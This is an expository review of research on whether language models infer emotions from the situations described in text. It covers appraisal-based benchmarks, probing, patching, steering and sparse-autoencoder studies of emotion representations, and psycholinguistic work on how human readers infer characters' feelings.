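A model that can recognise emotions in text without emotion words may still react to details that should not matter. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-Del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) asked five models to answer as a man or as a woman and name the emotion they would feel at the same events, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". All five models attributed different emotions to men and women, in line with common stereotypes.

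The labels would not have changed if they had depended only on the event. But the instructions tend to encourage stereotyping. An actor asked to play "a woman who has had an argument", knowing nothing else about her, has little to go on except ideas about women. In appraisal theory, gender should affect emotions only through a person's goals and beliefs, so a fairer test would state those and mention the gender in passing.

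The models may still have taken the argument into account. Anger and sadness are both sensible responses to an argument, and a label can depend on both the event and gender. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is a warning about what can influence a label and may not describe current chatbots.

### Stories built from appraisals

The opposite kind of test changes something that should affect the answer. *Emotionally Aligned?*, a 2025 doctoral symposium paper by Hota, Zhang and Jokinen, used 11 short stories about people using computers. An earlier study built each story around appraisals that psychologists associate with a particular emotion. Seven stories target fairly distinct emotions, such as pride, boredom and shame. The other four target anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, which are harder to tell apart.

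In the earlier study, 106 people either rated the strength of each emotion in the stories or chose the single best label. Six models later did the same, ten times per story. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the models' answers account for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means they account for none of it.

| Model | Rating, seven distinct emotions | Choosing, seven distinct emotions | Rating, four unpleasant emotions | Choosing, four unpleasant emotions |
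|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Hota and colleagues conclude that models capture the broad emotional pattern of a story but are not sensitive to the appraisals that separate similar emotions. The results suggest this, but they come from only four stories. GPT-4o had the best fit of any model when it rated the four unpleasant emotions and no fit when it chose between them, which seems more likely to reflect the small sample than a stable ability.

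The low scores for rating unpleasant emotions may also be due as much to the people's ratings as to the models. The typical error was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 for the distinct emotions. Errors this small can occur with a poor fit only if people's ratings barely varied, which would leave the models little variation to match.

There is better evidence that blame in particular was hard for models of this period. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2025) used scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can gain by betraying the other. All the models tested, including OpenAI's o3, linked events that help a person's goals more with joy than with anger. They were much less reliable at linking emotions with who was responsible, and Llama 3's ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between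 emotions.

A model with this weakness would identify the cancelled exam as bad news for the prepared student, but might not change its answer from "angry" to "sad" when told that a flood had closed the hall.

### Different situations, same emotion

Suppose two people feel guilty, one for forgetting a friend's birthday and the other for denting a borrowed car. The second person has a repair to arrange and perhaps an awkward conversation about money. A model could infer guilt from each situation and then treat the two cases alike.

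Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked for this in *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They assembled CoRE, a set of 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. In each scenario, the reader imagines that something has happened and is told which emotion they felt. The reader then rates the situation on 17 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was. Seventy-two people in the United States rated 30 scenarios each, and eight models rated all 270.

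Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how far apart the 17 ratings of a scenario were for different emotions, and how much they varied between scenarios for the same emotion. All eight models' ratings separated different emotions more than people's did, and varied less within each emotion. A simple program that guessed the emotion from the ratings had an F1 score of 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models'. Ratings from the newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, varied least within an emotion.

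Naming the emotion in the question could have produced this uniformity, so the researchers tried leaving the name out. The models' ratings then varied more, but still less than those of people who had seen the emotion named. The models also interpreted the scenario as a different emotion from the intended one in 47% of these replies, as classified by another model. That is high for scenarios that several people had checked, but there is no comparable figure for human readers.

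Uniform ratings are not obviously a fault. Appraisal theorists say that the relation between appraisals and emotions is stable, so a reader who had learned the theory perfectly would also rate most cases of guilt alike. The human ratings vary partly because different people rated different scenarios, whereas each model is a single rater, although the researchers report that their results hold when they allow for sampling noise. The result does suggest that models' appraisals lean towards the typical case of an emotion, which would matter most for someone whose guilt is unusual.

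Two further checks varied details that should not matter. When the same unpleasant events happened to somebody else instead of "you", the models rated them as less unpleasant and as requiring less effort. But giving the models a nationality barely changed the overall pattern. This is mildly reassuring after the results on gender, though the measure describes the spread of all the ratings and could miss a stereotyped answer about a particular event.

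### Asking the person who had the emotion

Most emotion tests take their right answers from other readers or from a theory. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the people who felt the emotions. The researchers recruited 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event. A chatbot asked each person what had happened, what they had wanted and how it had left them feeling, then turned the answers into a story of about 95 words, which the person could correct.

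The people who wrote the stories next answered five questions about the event in their own words, one for each of the appraisals in the table about the two students. The question for accountability was who or what they felt was most responsible. They then rated 22 more specific statements, such as "I am responsible for this situation", on a five-point scale. Finally, they rated how positive and how negative they had felt, and picked as many labels as they liked from ten groups of positive emotions and ten of negative ones.

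This gives a chain,

*s* → *r* → *a* → *e*,

from the situation (*s*) to the reasoning in the author's own words (*r*), the appraisal ratings (*a*) and the emotions (*e*). For 500 of the stories, five other people read only the story and answered the same questions as they thought the author would. Researchers can therefore compare a model with both the author and ordinary observers at every step.

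Sun and colleagues tested six models. PsyLLM is an open model with further training on artificial counselling conversations, and EmoLlama is an older one with extra training on emotion tasks. In the table, lower is better for the appraisal ratings and higher is better for the labels. The "per story" columns average the F1 scores for each story, and the last column averages the F1 scores for each emotion.

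| | Error in appraisal ratings | Negative labels, per story | Positive labels, per story | Positive labels, per emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 0.389 | 0.564 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.357 | 0.639 | 0.490 | 0.499 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.365 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 0.430 | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.466 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.395 | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.403 |
| PsyLLM (8B) | 0.349 | 0.593 | 0.441 | 0.394 |
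| EmoLlama (13B) | 0.443 | 0.532 | 0.224 | 0.322 |

Five of the six models matched the authors' negative labels better than the observers did. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still struggle to predict the emotions people say they felt, but people are not very good at this task either.

When the researchers scored each story, observers did better on positive labels than the best model, with 0.615 against 0.556. When they scored by emotion, Claude and GPT-5.2 did slightly better than observers. This may be because more than half of the authors reported no positive emotion, and a model's score for a story can drop sharply if it picks one anyway. The scoring method doesn't explain every gap, though. Claude picked "hopeful" for only 43% of the authors who had felt it, while observers picked it for 60%.

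Sun and colleagues found that models had most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. They note that children also understand control and accountability later than whether an event matters and whether it helps or hurts. But the adult observers also made larger errors on most of these statements, and Claude's errors were smaller than theirs on 20 of the 22. The weakness with blame that Yeo and Jaidka found persists in some results. GPT-5.2's error on whether somebody else was responsible was 0.451, compared with 0.402 for observers.

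The evidence about the models' reasoning is harder to interpret. Two evaluators compared the models' answers to the five questions with the story authors' own answers for 100 stories. They judged 57% of Claude's answers and 45% of the observers' answers consistent with the author's. When asked to pick the best answer, they chose an observer's 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models fall short on appraisal reasoning, but the evaluators rarely agreed on the best answer (kappa 0.10), so this part of the study is weak evidence.

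In one story, a model paid closer attention than a person did. A friend's mother had died at 96 after a long illness, and the writer felt "OK" because they were used to death at their age. When asked how the situation had helped or hurt them, the writer said it hadn't really done either. The human observer assumed it had hurt the writer, while Claude answered that it hadn't, apart from some frustration at having to help from a distance.

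The labels are a poor test of whether a model responds to the situation or to surface cues, because the chatbot had asked the writers how they felt and many of their stories state those feelings. In one story, a family's flight to Disneyland Paris is cancelled just before take-off, and the writer reports feeling "very, very angry and heartbroken". A model could choose "angry" and "sad" from those words with almost no information about the flight.

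### Swapping the explanation

Sun and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on such cues. They gave a model a story with its author's explanation, then the same story with an observer's explanation, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They used only cases where the author and the observer had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint.

Suppose the prepared student's story leaves out why the university cancelled the exam. The student explains that a careless administrator lost the papers, and strongly agrees that someone else is responsible. An observer assumes that a storm closed the hall, and disagrees that anyone else is responsible. A model that uses these explanations should rate someone else's responsibility lower when it reads the observer's explanation than when it reads the student's.

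If *f* is the model's rating, *r*₁ and *r*₃ are the author's and the observer's explanations, and *a*₁ and *a*₃ are their own ratings, the two changes to compare are

*f*(*s*, *r*₃) − *f*(*s*, *r*₁)  and  *a*₃ − *a*₁.

The researchers calculated the correlation between changes in the model's ratings and changes in the human ratings across all suitable cases. A high correlation means the model's ratings moved in the same direction as the human ones, and moved more where the human ratings differed more. They made similar comparisons for the strength of the emotions and for how often each label appeared.

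For the appraisal ratings, Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen showed moderate to strong correlations on most appraisals. Llama and PsyLLM responded more weakly, and EmoLlama hardly at all. For the emotion labels, the response was strongest when the explanations differed over how much the event mattered or whether it was good or bad. In every model, the response was weaker for positive labels than for negative ones.

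Llama and PsyLLM stand out because both had beaten the observers on negative labels. They most likely took the labels from the story, which often names the feeling, and made little use of the explanation. A model that does this gets "angry" right for the Disneyland story but gives the same answer whatever explanation comes with it. Small size cannot be the only reason, since Qwen is about as small and responded well. PsyLLM had the lowest error of all on the appraisal ratings, so it could predict how people typically rate such events, even though it adjusted little to a different view of an event.

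A weak response can be reasonable, because the model still has the author's story and a sensible reader might trust it over an observer's guess. Nor does a strong response prove understanding, since the explanations themselves contain emotional language. The observer of the Disneyland story called the cancellation "a massive disappointment to my kids", and a model could react to the word "disappointment" alone.

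Most importantly, the swap changes the explanation but not the event, so it tests whether a model can use an appraisal stated in the text. A reader of the student's message usually has to infer the appraisal from the event, and a model could pass this test without being able to do that.

Another of the study's experiments suggests that this step is difficult for the models. Giving them the author's explanation reduced the error in every model's appraisal ratings, but most models did worse when given explanations they had written themselves. GPT-5.2's score for negative labels fell by 0.103 and Claude's by 0.055. Sun and colleagues noticed that the models tended to exaggerate in their explanations. The parent on the cancelled flight had said only that the trip mattered a lot, but Claude, writing as the parent, described "a magical moment stolen from them". The emotional wording that the models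 added may have misled them.

### How far the answer depends on the model

Small programs trained to label emotions best fit the sceptics' description. BERT lost most of its correct answers as the cues disappeared, and a program that did well on GoEmotions did very poorly on scenes without emotion words. For these programs, a good score on ordinary comments is very little evidence that they have used the event described.

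The evidence on chatbots up to about 2024 is mixed. One study found that ChatGPT's emotion labels were sensitive to wording, and another found that five models' labels were sensitive to gender, but neither shows how much the models relied on the event itself when they answered correctly. The experiment with Amy's college applications is better evidence that models of this period responded to the facts of a story.

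The models of 2026 clearly use more than surface cues. GPT-5.5 could often name an emotion that no word in the scene revealed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 adjusted their answers when the explanation of an event changed. It is no longer plausible that their labels are hollow, meaning unconnected to the situation. But these models still favour the typical case, and emotional wording can still mislead them. Open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters differ so much that one can infer little about Qwen from a result for Llama.

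None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and none tested recent models by changing one fact at a time, as the experiment with Amy did with older ones. The claim that a recent model's labels depend on the triggering event therefore rests partly on results from older models and partly on less direct tests.

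## What a model's internal activity shows

Two programs can give the same answer for different reasons, as Program A and Program B did with "exam cancelled". One way to tell such programs apart is to change the text, and another is to examine what happens between the text and the answer. Researchers can record every number an open language model calculates while it processes the prepared student's message, then change any of those numbers and observe the result, which nobody can do with a human reader.

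If a model works out an emotion label from the situation, its internal activity should contain information about that situation, such as whether the event was bad for the student and who was to blame. Little of this information should be present if the model only reacts to words like "devastated". Piantadosi and Hill would count such information as evidence about meaning, but Searle would not.

### How researchers read and change the activity

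A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. The model uses the last token's list to choose the next token, so researchers usually examine that list.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. To make a probe for relief, a researcher runs the model on many messages, some of which express relief, and records the activity at one layer. The probe then learns a set of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that

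**w** · **x** + *b*

is positive when the activity **x** comes from a message expressing relief, and negative otherwise. (The dot means multiplying each number in **x** by its weight and adding up the results.) The weights define a direction, and activity further along that direction gets a higher score for relief. The last step is to try the probe on new messages.

If a probe does well on new messages, the model's activity contains information about relief, but the model may not use that information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss a similar worry about climate models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. A classifier could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but that wouldn't mean the climate model understands jet streams.

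To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal activity. In activation patching, they run the model on one text, copy its activity at some layer, and paste it over the activity for a second text. Suppose the first text is from a student who is angry because an administrator lost the exam papers, and the second is from a student who is sad because a flood closed the hall. If the model now answers "angry" for the second text, the copied activity affects the label. The choice of layer matters a lot because the model has already computed its answer by the last few layers, so copying activity from them transfers the answer without showing how the model reached it.

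Steering means adding activity in a chosen direction, often one that a probe has found. Anthropic's researchers set a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model said it was the bridge. Strong enough steering can evidently produce an answer unrelated to the question. Steering therefore shows that a direction can influence the answer, but not that it normally does.

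### What would count as understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three kinds that a model might have.

The most basic kind of understanding is conceptual, in which a model connects the different forms that one thing can take. A model with a concept of relief would have an internal feature that becomes active when a student writes "phew", when she describes a cancelled exam without saying how she feels, and when she does either in French. The feature should also respond strongly only to relief, and it should influence what the model writes.

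The second kind is a grasp of the current state of the world, which the model updates as things change. The best example comes from Othello, a board game in which each move can flip several of the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves, and it learned to produce legal moves. Probes could read the state of every square from the model's activity. When the researchers changed the internal record of a disc, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

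The third kind is a grasp of the principle behind many separate facts. One small network learned to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data. Later it developed a general method, which amounts to rotating points around a circle, and could then do sums it had never seen.

For emotions, the counterpart of the Othello board would be a record of what the event means to the person. That record should change when the meaning changes, even if the wording hardly does. Changing only the record should change the label as appraisal theory predicts. The counterpart of the circle would be a procedure that compares what happened with what the person wanted, whatever the event.

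Even strong evidence of a mechanism inside a model doesn't show that the model always uses it. The Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves of a game, possibly because simpler rules were good enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz think that sophisticated mechanisms and shortcuts coexist in the same model. A model could therefore have a good mechanism for judging emotions and still answer "sadness" just because the text contains the word "sad".

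### Grief without the word

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, looked for emotion in models' internal activity when the text contained no emotion words. In one vignette, a woman sits at a kitchen table set for two. The second plate is untouched, and a man's photograph and a small urn are across from her.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes like this, covering eight emotions. Each emotion appears in three settings, so grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts on the same topics were emotionally neutral. For comparison, Keeman used 80 texts that do contain emotion words. Keeman tested three small open models, each before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

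The table shows AUROC scores. When a probe separates emotional from neutral texts, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen emotional text a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. For eight emotions, AUROC is usually an average of similar comparisons. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which of eight emotions, with emotion words | Which of eight emotions, no emotion words |
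|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-trained | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-trained | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. They did 1% to 7% worse at telling the eight emotions apart when the vignettes had no emotion words, with the largest drops in the smallest model. Keeman concludes that models use separate mechanisms to detect emotion and to identify which emotion it is, and that only the second depends partly on emotion words.

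A perfect score can also mean that the test was easy. The neutral texts were flatter and more procedural than the emotional ones, so the probe might only have learned to recognise vivid writing. Keeman checked this on the smallest model with 24 detailed but neutral descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats, and the probe classified none of them as emotional. But these descriptions also lack danger, urgency and interaction between people, and the probe could be responding to any of those. A harder comparison would use lively scenes between people with nothing at stake.

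The scores for eight emotions are less impressive than they look. Keeman compares them with 12.5%, the chance of picking the right emotion out of eight, but guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The score of 0.933 also does not mean that the probe was right 93% of the time. There are seven vignettes about other emotions for every one about grief, so a probe can rank most of them correctly and still make a fair number of mistakes.

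An urn is also a surface cue for grief, although it is not an emotion word. The probes may have learned to recognise the settings rather than the emotions, because each emotion had only four vignettes per setting, and the probes could train on some of these and be tested on the rest. Keeman tried to rule this out by checking whether the same emotion produced similar activity inside the models across settings. No emotion passed in any model, but there were too few vignettes for a failure to mean much.

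Testing the probes on the collection they were not trained on gives a better answer to this objection. Probes trained only on the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words, which ordinary people had written about events in their own lives. A probe that had learned only to associate urns with grief would not score that well. Probes trained on the texts with emotion words scored lower on the vignettes, at 0.81 to 0.94, apparently because they had come to rely on those words.

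Keeman, the study's only author, also wrote the vignettes, and no independent readers checked that they convey the intended emotions. If most people think the woman at the table seems lonely, a probe's failure to detect "grief" may not be an error. Keeman plans a follow-up with other clinicians and has published all the materials, so others can check them.

### What did the patch carry over?

Keeman's claim about two mechanisms also relies on patching. Keeman copied activity from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of vignettes. The patch succeeded in up to seven of eight pairs when the two texts conveyed the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs when they conveyed different emotions, such as rage and grief. Keeman takes this to mean that the patch carried over a signal that something emotional was present, rather than which emotion it was, and that with this signal boosted,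 the model identified the right emotion from the vignette.

The paper describes a patch as successful if the model's answer moves towards the emotion of the text that the activity came from. By that definition, copying from a rage text into a grief vignette moved the answer towards rage every time, so the patch did transfer the specific emotion. But Keeman's conclusion makes sense only if success meant naming the vignette's own emotion correctly. Copying activity from neutral texts, which should not produce the boost, would also have been a useful test. The patching is therefore weak support for two mechanisms, and most of the evidence for them comes from the probes.

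Keeman also set the output of each layer's attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, to zero, one layer at a time. In the smallest instruction-trained model, accuracy on the vignettes fell by more than 20% for 12 of the 16 attention components. Only one had that effect when the texts contained emotion words. This could be because the model had to combine several details to recognise grief at the kitchen table. The model may also just have been less certain of its answers on the vignettes, making them easier to disrupt. In the larger models, hardly any single attention component mattered for either kind of text.

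By Beckmann and Queloz's standard, Keeman has decent evidence that the models connect varied descriptions of an emotion, but much less evidence that they use this connection in their answers. The study doesn't look for a record of what the event means to the person. Relief and frustration over the cancelled exam are both "emotional", so a model could detect emotion in both students without distinguishing the relieved one from the frustrated one.

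### Emotion vectors in Claude

The Anthropic study that Goldenberg and Gross discuss examines a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character experiencing that emotion. They averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is the emotion's vector, a direction in the activity that researchers can use much as they would use a probe's direction. They also removed patterns common in neutral texts.

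To test whether the vectors respond to situations, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, a daughter takes her first steps, and in another, a colleague gets promoted for work the writer did. The vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. Some messages contain other strong cues, though. The writer meant to be guilty feels "terrible", and the one meant to be angry wants to scream.

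The tests of negation and of who feels which emotion are more convincing, even though they use emotion words, because a program that reacted only to the presence of those words would fail both. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced a similar response at the emotion word, but in later layers the response to the negated version fell to nearly zero. In the other test, the text described one person feeling one emotion and a second person feeling another. When it later referred to one of them again, the model's representation of that person's emotion became active, while its representation of the other person's emotion stayed low.

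It is not always clear whose emotion a vector reflects. The researchers took many of their measurements at the colon after "Assistant", just before Claude starts to reply. Activity there correlated at 0.87 with the emotional tone of the coming reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. Strong activity in the "sad" vector at that point may therefore reflect Claude's coming sympathetic reply as much as the user's feelings.

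### When only the dose changes

Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote message templates in which only a number changes, and examined the model's activity on one of them layer by layer. In it, a user who feels great and has no pain has just taken some Tylenol (the painkiller paracetamol) and wants help getting more. The dose is a safe 1,000 milligrams in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 in the other. A shorter template only mentions a dose taken for back pain.

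In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active with the larger dose. This is a good test in one respect. The user is cheerful and the wording is almost identical in both versions, so nothing in the tone would lead a program to respond with fear.

Claude is unlikely to be reacting to an "8" as more alarming than a "1" regardless of context, which would be the simplest way to associate large numbers with fear. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit itself, and the difference grew only as the model combined the digit with the rest of the message.

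A more plausible version is that a large quantity makes any message more intense. The painkiller templates alone cannot rule this out, because a larger dose is always more dangerous. A template in which a larger number is good news, such as one about how many days a patient's insulin will last, would separate the two explanations. So would a harmless message with the same number, such as one about walking 8,000 steps.

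Claude has surely read many warnings about large doses of Tylenol, but this is compatible with understanding the message. A nurse who is alarmed by the message relies on the same kind of knowledge, and using it to interpret this user's situation is part of understanding what the user wrote.

The user in this example is not afraid. Kenny's formal object of fear is danger, and the vector seems to follow the danger even though the only person in the message feels wonderful. That is closer to an appraisal of the situation than to an emotion label for the user. (It may partly be preparation for an alarmed reply, but the difference already appears in the user's message.)

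Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing an internal record that changes with the meaning of an event while the wording stays the same. Steering with the vectors changed Claude's own writing and its stated preferences among activities, but the study doesn't show that Claude uses the record to judge other people's feelings.

### Why disgust is harder than fear

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce each label. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activity as a list of many thousands of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. In the basic version, training minimises

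‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + *β*‖**z**‖₁,

where **h** is the model's activity, **z** is the list of features and **ĥ** is an attempt to rebuild the activity from that list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises features that are not zero, and *β* sets how heavily. The features that remain active are often easier to interpret than the original numbers.

The researchers ran seven open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotion. They set features to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the right label changed. On average, about 250 features per model accounted for much of the effect across six emotions. The table gives results for four of the emotions.

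| Emotion | Average number of features | Average effect of one feature | F1 score for naming the emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Shu and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with disgust to its many weak features, which overlap with those for anger. About 12% of the features that mattered for either emotion mattered for both, and the two sets tended to be active on the same texts. When the researchers copied disgust features into a model's processing of another text, its answer often changed to "anger".

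The overlap with anger is a reasonable explanation, but the number and strength of the features explain much less. The models recognised surprise worst, though it has a few strong features, as fear does, and they recognised sadness well, though it depends on many weak ones. Shu and colleagues suggest that the models recognise surprise poorly because it is close to joy. They also point out that people often feel disgust and anger together, so some of the overlap may be accurate.

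Amplifying the disgust features improved the models' recognition of disgust. Using labelled examples to adjust the strength of all the selected features raised the F1 score from 0.42 to 0.68 for disgust and from 0.32 to 0.47 for surprise. The models had evidently contained information about disgust that they were not using well, which a probe alone cannot show. Part of the problem may have been a bias against choosing the word "disgust", since adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the disgust score, to about 0.55.

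Emotion words don't seem to explain the result. The adjustment still raised the average F1 score from 0.54 to 0.65 after the researchers removed texts containing words closely associated with a label and balanced the emotions.

This is better evidence than Keeman's that particular features affect the label, but the disgust features are not specific enough to meet Beckmann and Queloz's standard for a concept. The study provides little evidence about how the features depend on the event. The one hint that they do is that, in some models, the disgust features fell into groups for bodily contamination and breaches of social norms, and the joy features into groups for enjoying company and achieving something.

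### Changing who is to blame

The most direct work on appraisal is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025). It uses a collection by Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger in which people described an event, named the emotion they had felt and rated their appraisals of the event. Keeman criticises earlier studies, including this one, for using texts with emotion words. But many of the descriptions may have none, judging by the paper's examples, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife".

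They first looked for the layers where ten models form the emotion label, using only texts that each model had labelled correctly. Both probes and patching pointed to the middle layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the full activity at the last token from one text to another had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 of 16 it usually transferred the first text's label. When the task was to repeat the first word of the text, the last layers mattered most, so this model doesn't form all its answers in the middle layers. These results show where the model forms the label, but not what the label depends on.

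Tak and colleagues then trained probes to predict the writers' appraisals, including how pleasant the event was and how far somebody else was responsible for it. Each probe gives a direction. From each direction they removed whatever it shared with the directions for the other appraisals, which left a vector **z**. They then changed the activity **x** at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B to

**x** + *β* **z** / ‖**z**‖.

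Dividing by the length of **z** means that *β* alone sets the size of the push. A negative *β* lowers the appraisal.

| Change to the internal appraisal | Labels that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasant | Joy and pride |
| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt and anger |
| Someone else more responsible | Anger |
| Someone else less responsible | Guilt |
| More pleasant, and someone else less responsible | Pride, with no joy |
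| Less pleasant, and someone else less responsible | Guilt and fear, with no anger |

The result is striking for a model with about a billion parameters. The pattern is what one would expect from Ellsworth and Smith's work on blame, and it is fairly specific, since raising pleasantness produced either joy or only pride, depending on who was responsible.

A less interesting explanation is that the direction for "someone else is responsible" may be partly a direction for the word "anger", because in the texts the probes learned from, events that somebody else caused often made the writer angry. Tak and colleagues removed the direction's overlap with other appraisals but not with the emotions. They also found that appraisal and emotion directions overlap in the earlier layers but no longer do by the last ones, where steering had no effect. This fits their view that the model builds emotions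 from appraisals in the middle layers, but it also fits the view that steering works only where it pushes the label directly. They acknowledge that the appraisals may merely be correlated with the emotions.

One test would be to ask the steered model another question. If strengthening the "someone else is responsible" direction changes only the emotion label, the direction probably just pushes the model towards answering "anger". If the model also starts to say that the administrator should apologise, the direction more likely has something to do with blame.

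Steering also doesn't test whether a model can get the appraisal from the event, as a reader must, because the researchers supplied the new appraisal themselves. Suppose a researcher edits the prepared student's message to report a flooded hall instead of lost exam papers. The internal value for "someone else is responsible" should fall, and the model's answer should change from "angry" to "sad". If the researcher then restored only the old value and the answer returned to "angry", that would be equivalent to changing one disc on the Othello board. Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence for something like the first step, for danger in a large model, and Tak and colleagues have evidence for something like the last, for blame in a very small one. None of the four studies follows a change in the event through an appraisal to the label in a single model.

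## What success or failure with emotions says about reading in general

If researchers traced a change in the event through a model, from the flooded hall to the lower value for blame to the answer "sad", they would have good evidence that the model understands why the student feels as he does. It is less clear what this would show about how well the model reads other kinds of text, such as a lease.

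What a model's success or failure with emotions shows about its reading in general depends on how understanding emotions relates to understanding texts. Understanding emotions could be necessary, so that nobody can understand a text without it. It could be sufficient, so that anyone who has it can understand other texts too. Or it could be diagnostic, which means only that a reader who has it is more likely to understand other texts. A fever is diagnostic of infection in this sense, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes.

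### What readers keep in mind

Psychologists think that readers build a situation model, a mental representation of what a story describes, by combining the text with what they already know. According to *Contributions of emotion understanding to narrative comprehension in children and adults* (Mouw, Van Leijenhorst and colleagues, 2017), this model includes the setting, the events, and the main character's goals, motives and emotions. Emotions often arise from a character's goals and lead to actions, so they help a reader see why one event follows another.

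Even a question about food can depend on how a character feels. In the story about the burned hamburger, which Schank's programs answered questions about, the man storms out because he is angry, and his storming out is part of why people infer that he didn't eat the hamburger.

Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson (1992) tested whether readers represent feelings that a story leaves out. In one of their stories, a character steals money from a shop where his best friend works, and later learns that his friend has lost the job. The final sentence names an emotion that either fits the story (guilt) or clashes with it (pride). *Assessing the automaticity of moral processing* gives another example, in which a woman visits a nursing home and learns that a resident has died. The last sentence is either "She couldn't remember when she'd felt this much sadness" or the same sentence with "joy" in place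 of "sadness".

People read a story's final sentence more slowly when it named the opposite of the emotion the story implied. In a second experiment, the implied emotion and the wrong one were both unpleasant, such as boredom and anger. Readers still slowed down, but by less, so they had apparently worked out more than whether the character felt good or bad. In a third, people only had to say the emotion word aloud, and they were slower when it didn't fit the story.

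The effect also appears in Mandarin. *Pragmatic Competence Modulates Counterfactual Emotion Processing* (2026) tracked readers' eye movements and found that they spent an average of 372 milliseconds on words that clashed with a character's implied regret or relief, and 291 milliseconds on words that fitted.

Gernsbacher and colleagues concluded that readers represent characters' specific emotions as a normal part of reading. Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo (2007), in *Emotion inferences during reading comprehension*, doubt this. A reader who had not thought about the woman's feelings might still stumble over "joy" because joy is hard to fit with a death.

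As a check, 24 students also read stories without emotional content. Some sentences in these stories fitted well enough, but nobody would have inferred them in advance, such as "I take the train" after "The weather is nice". Other sentences made no sense in their context. The difference in reading time between sentences that fitted and sentences that didn't was about the same for emotions as for these neutral stories, but it was larger for sentences about what the character physically did.

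In earlier experiments by Gygax and others, people also read "sad", "depressed" and "useless" equally quickly at the end of the same story. They favoured one emotion only when the researchers asked them to choose. Gygax and colleagues suggest that readers usually represent something less specific than an emotion, such as how the character might behave, and work out the exact emotion only if they have the time or a reason to.

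With 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The neutral sentences also came second in their stories, while the emotional ones came last. But if Gygax and colleagues are right, people can follow a story before they settle on an emotion label. A model that picks a slightly wrong word, as GPT-5.5 did when it answered "relief" instead of "joy", may also have followed the story.

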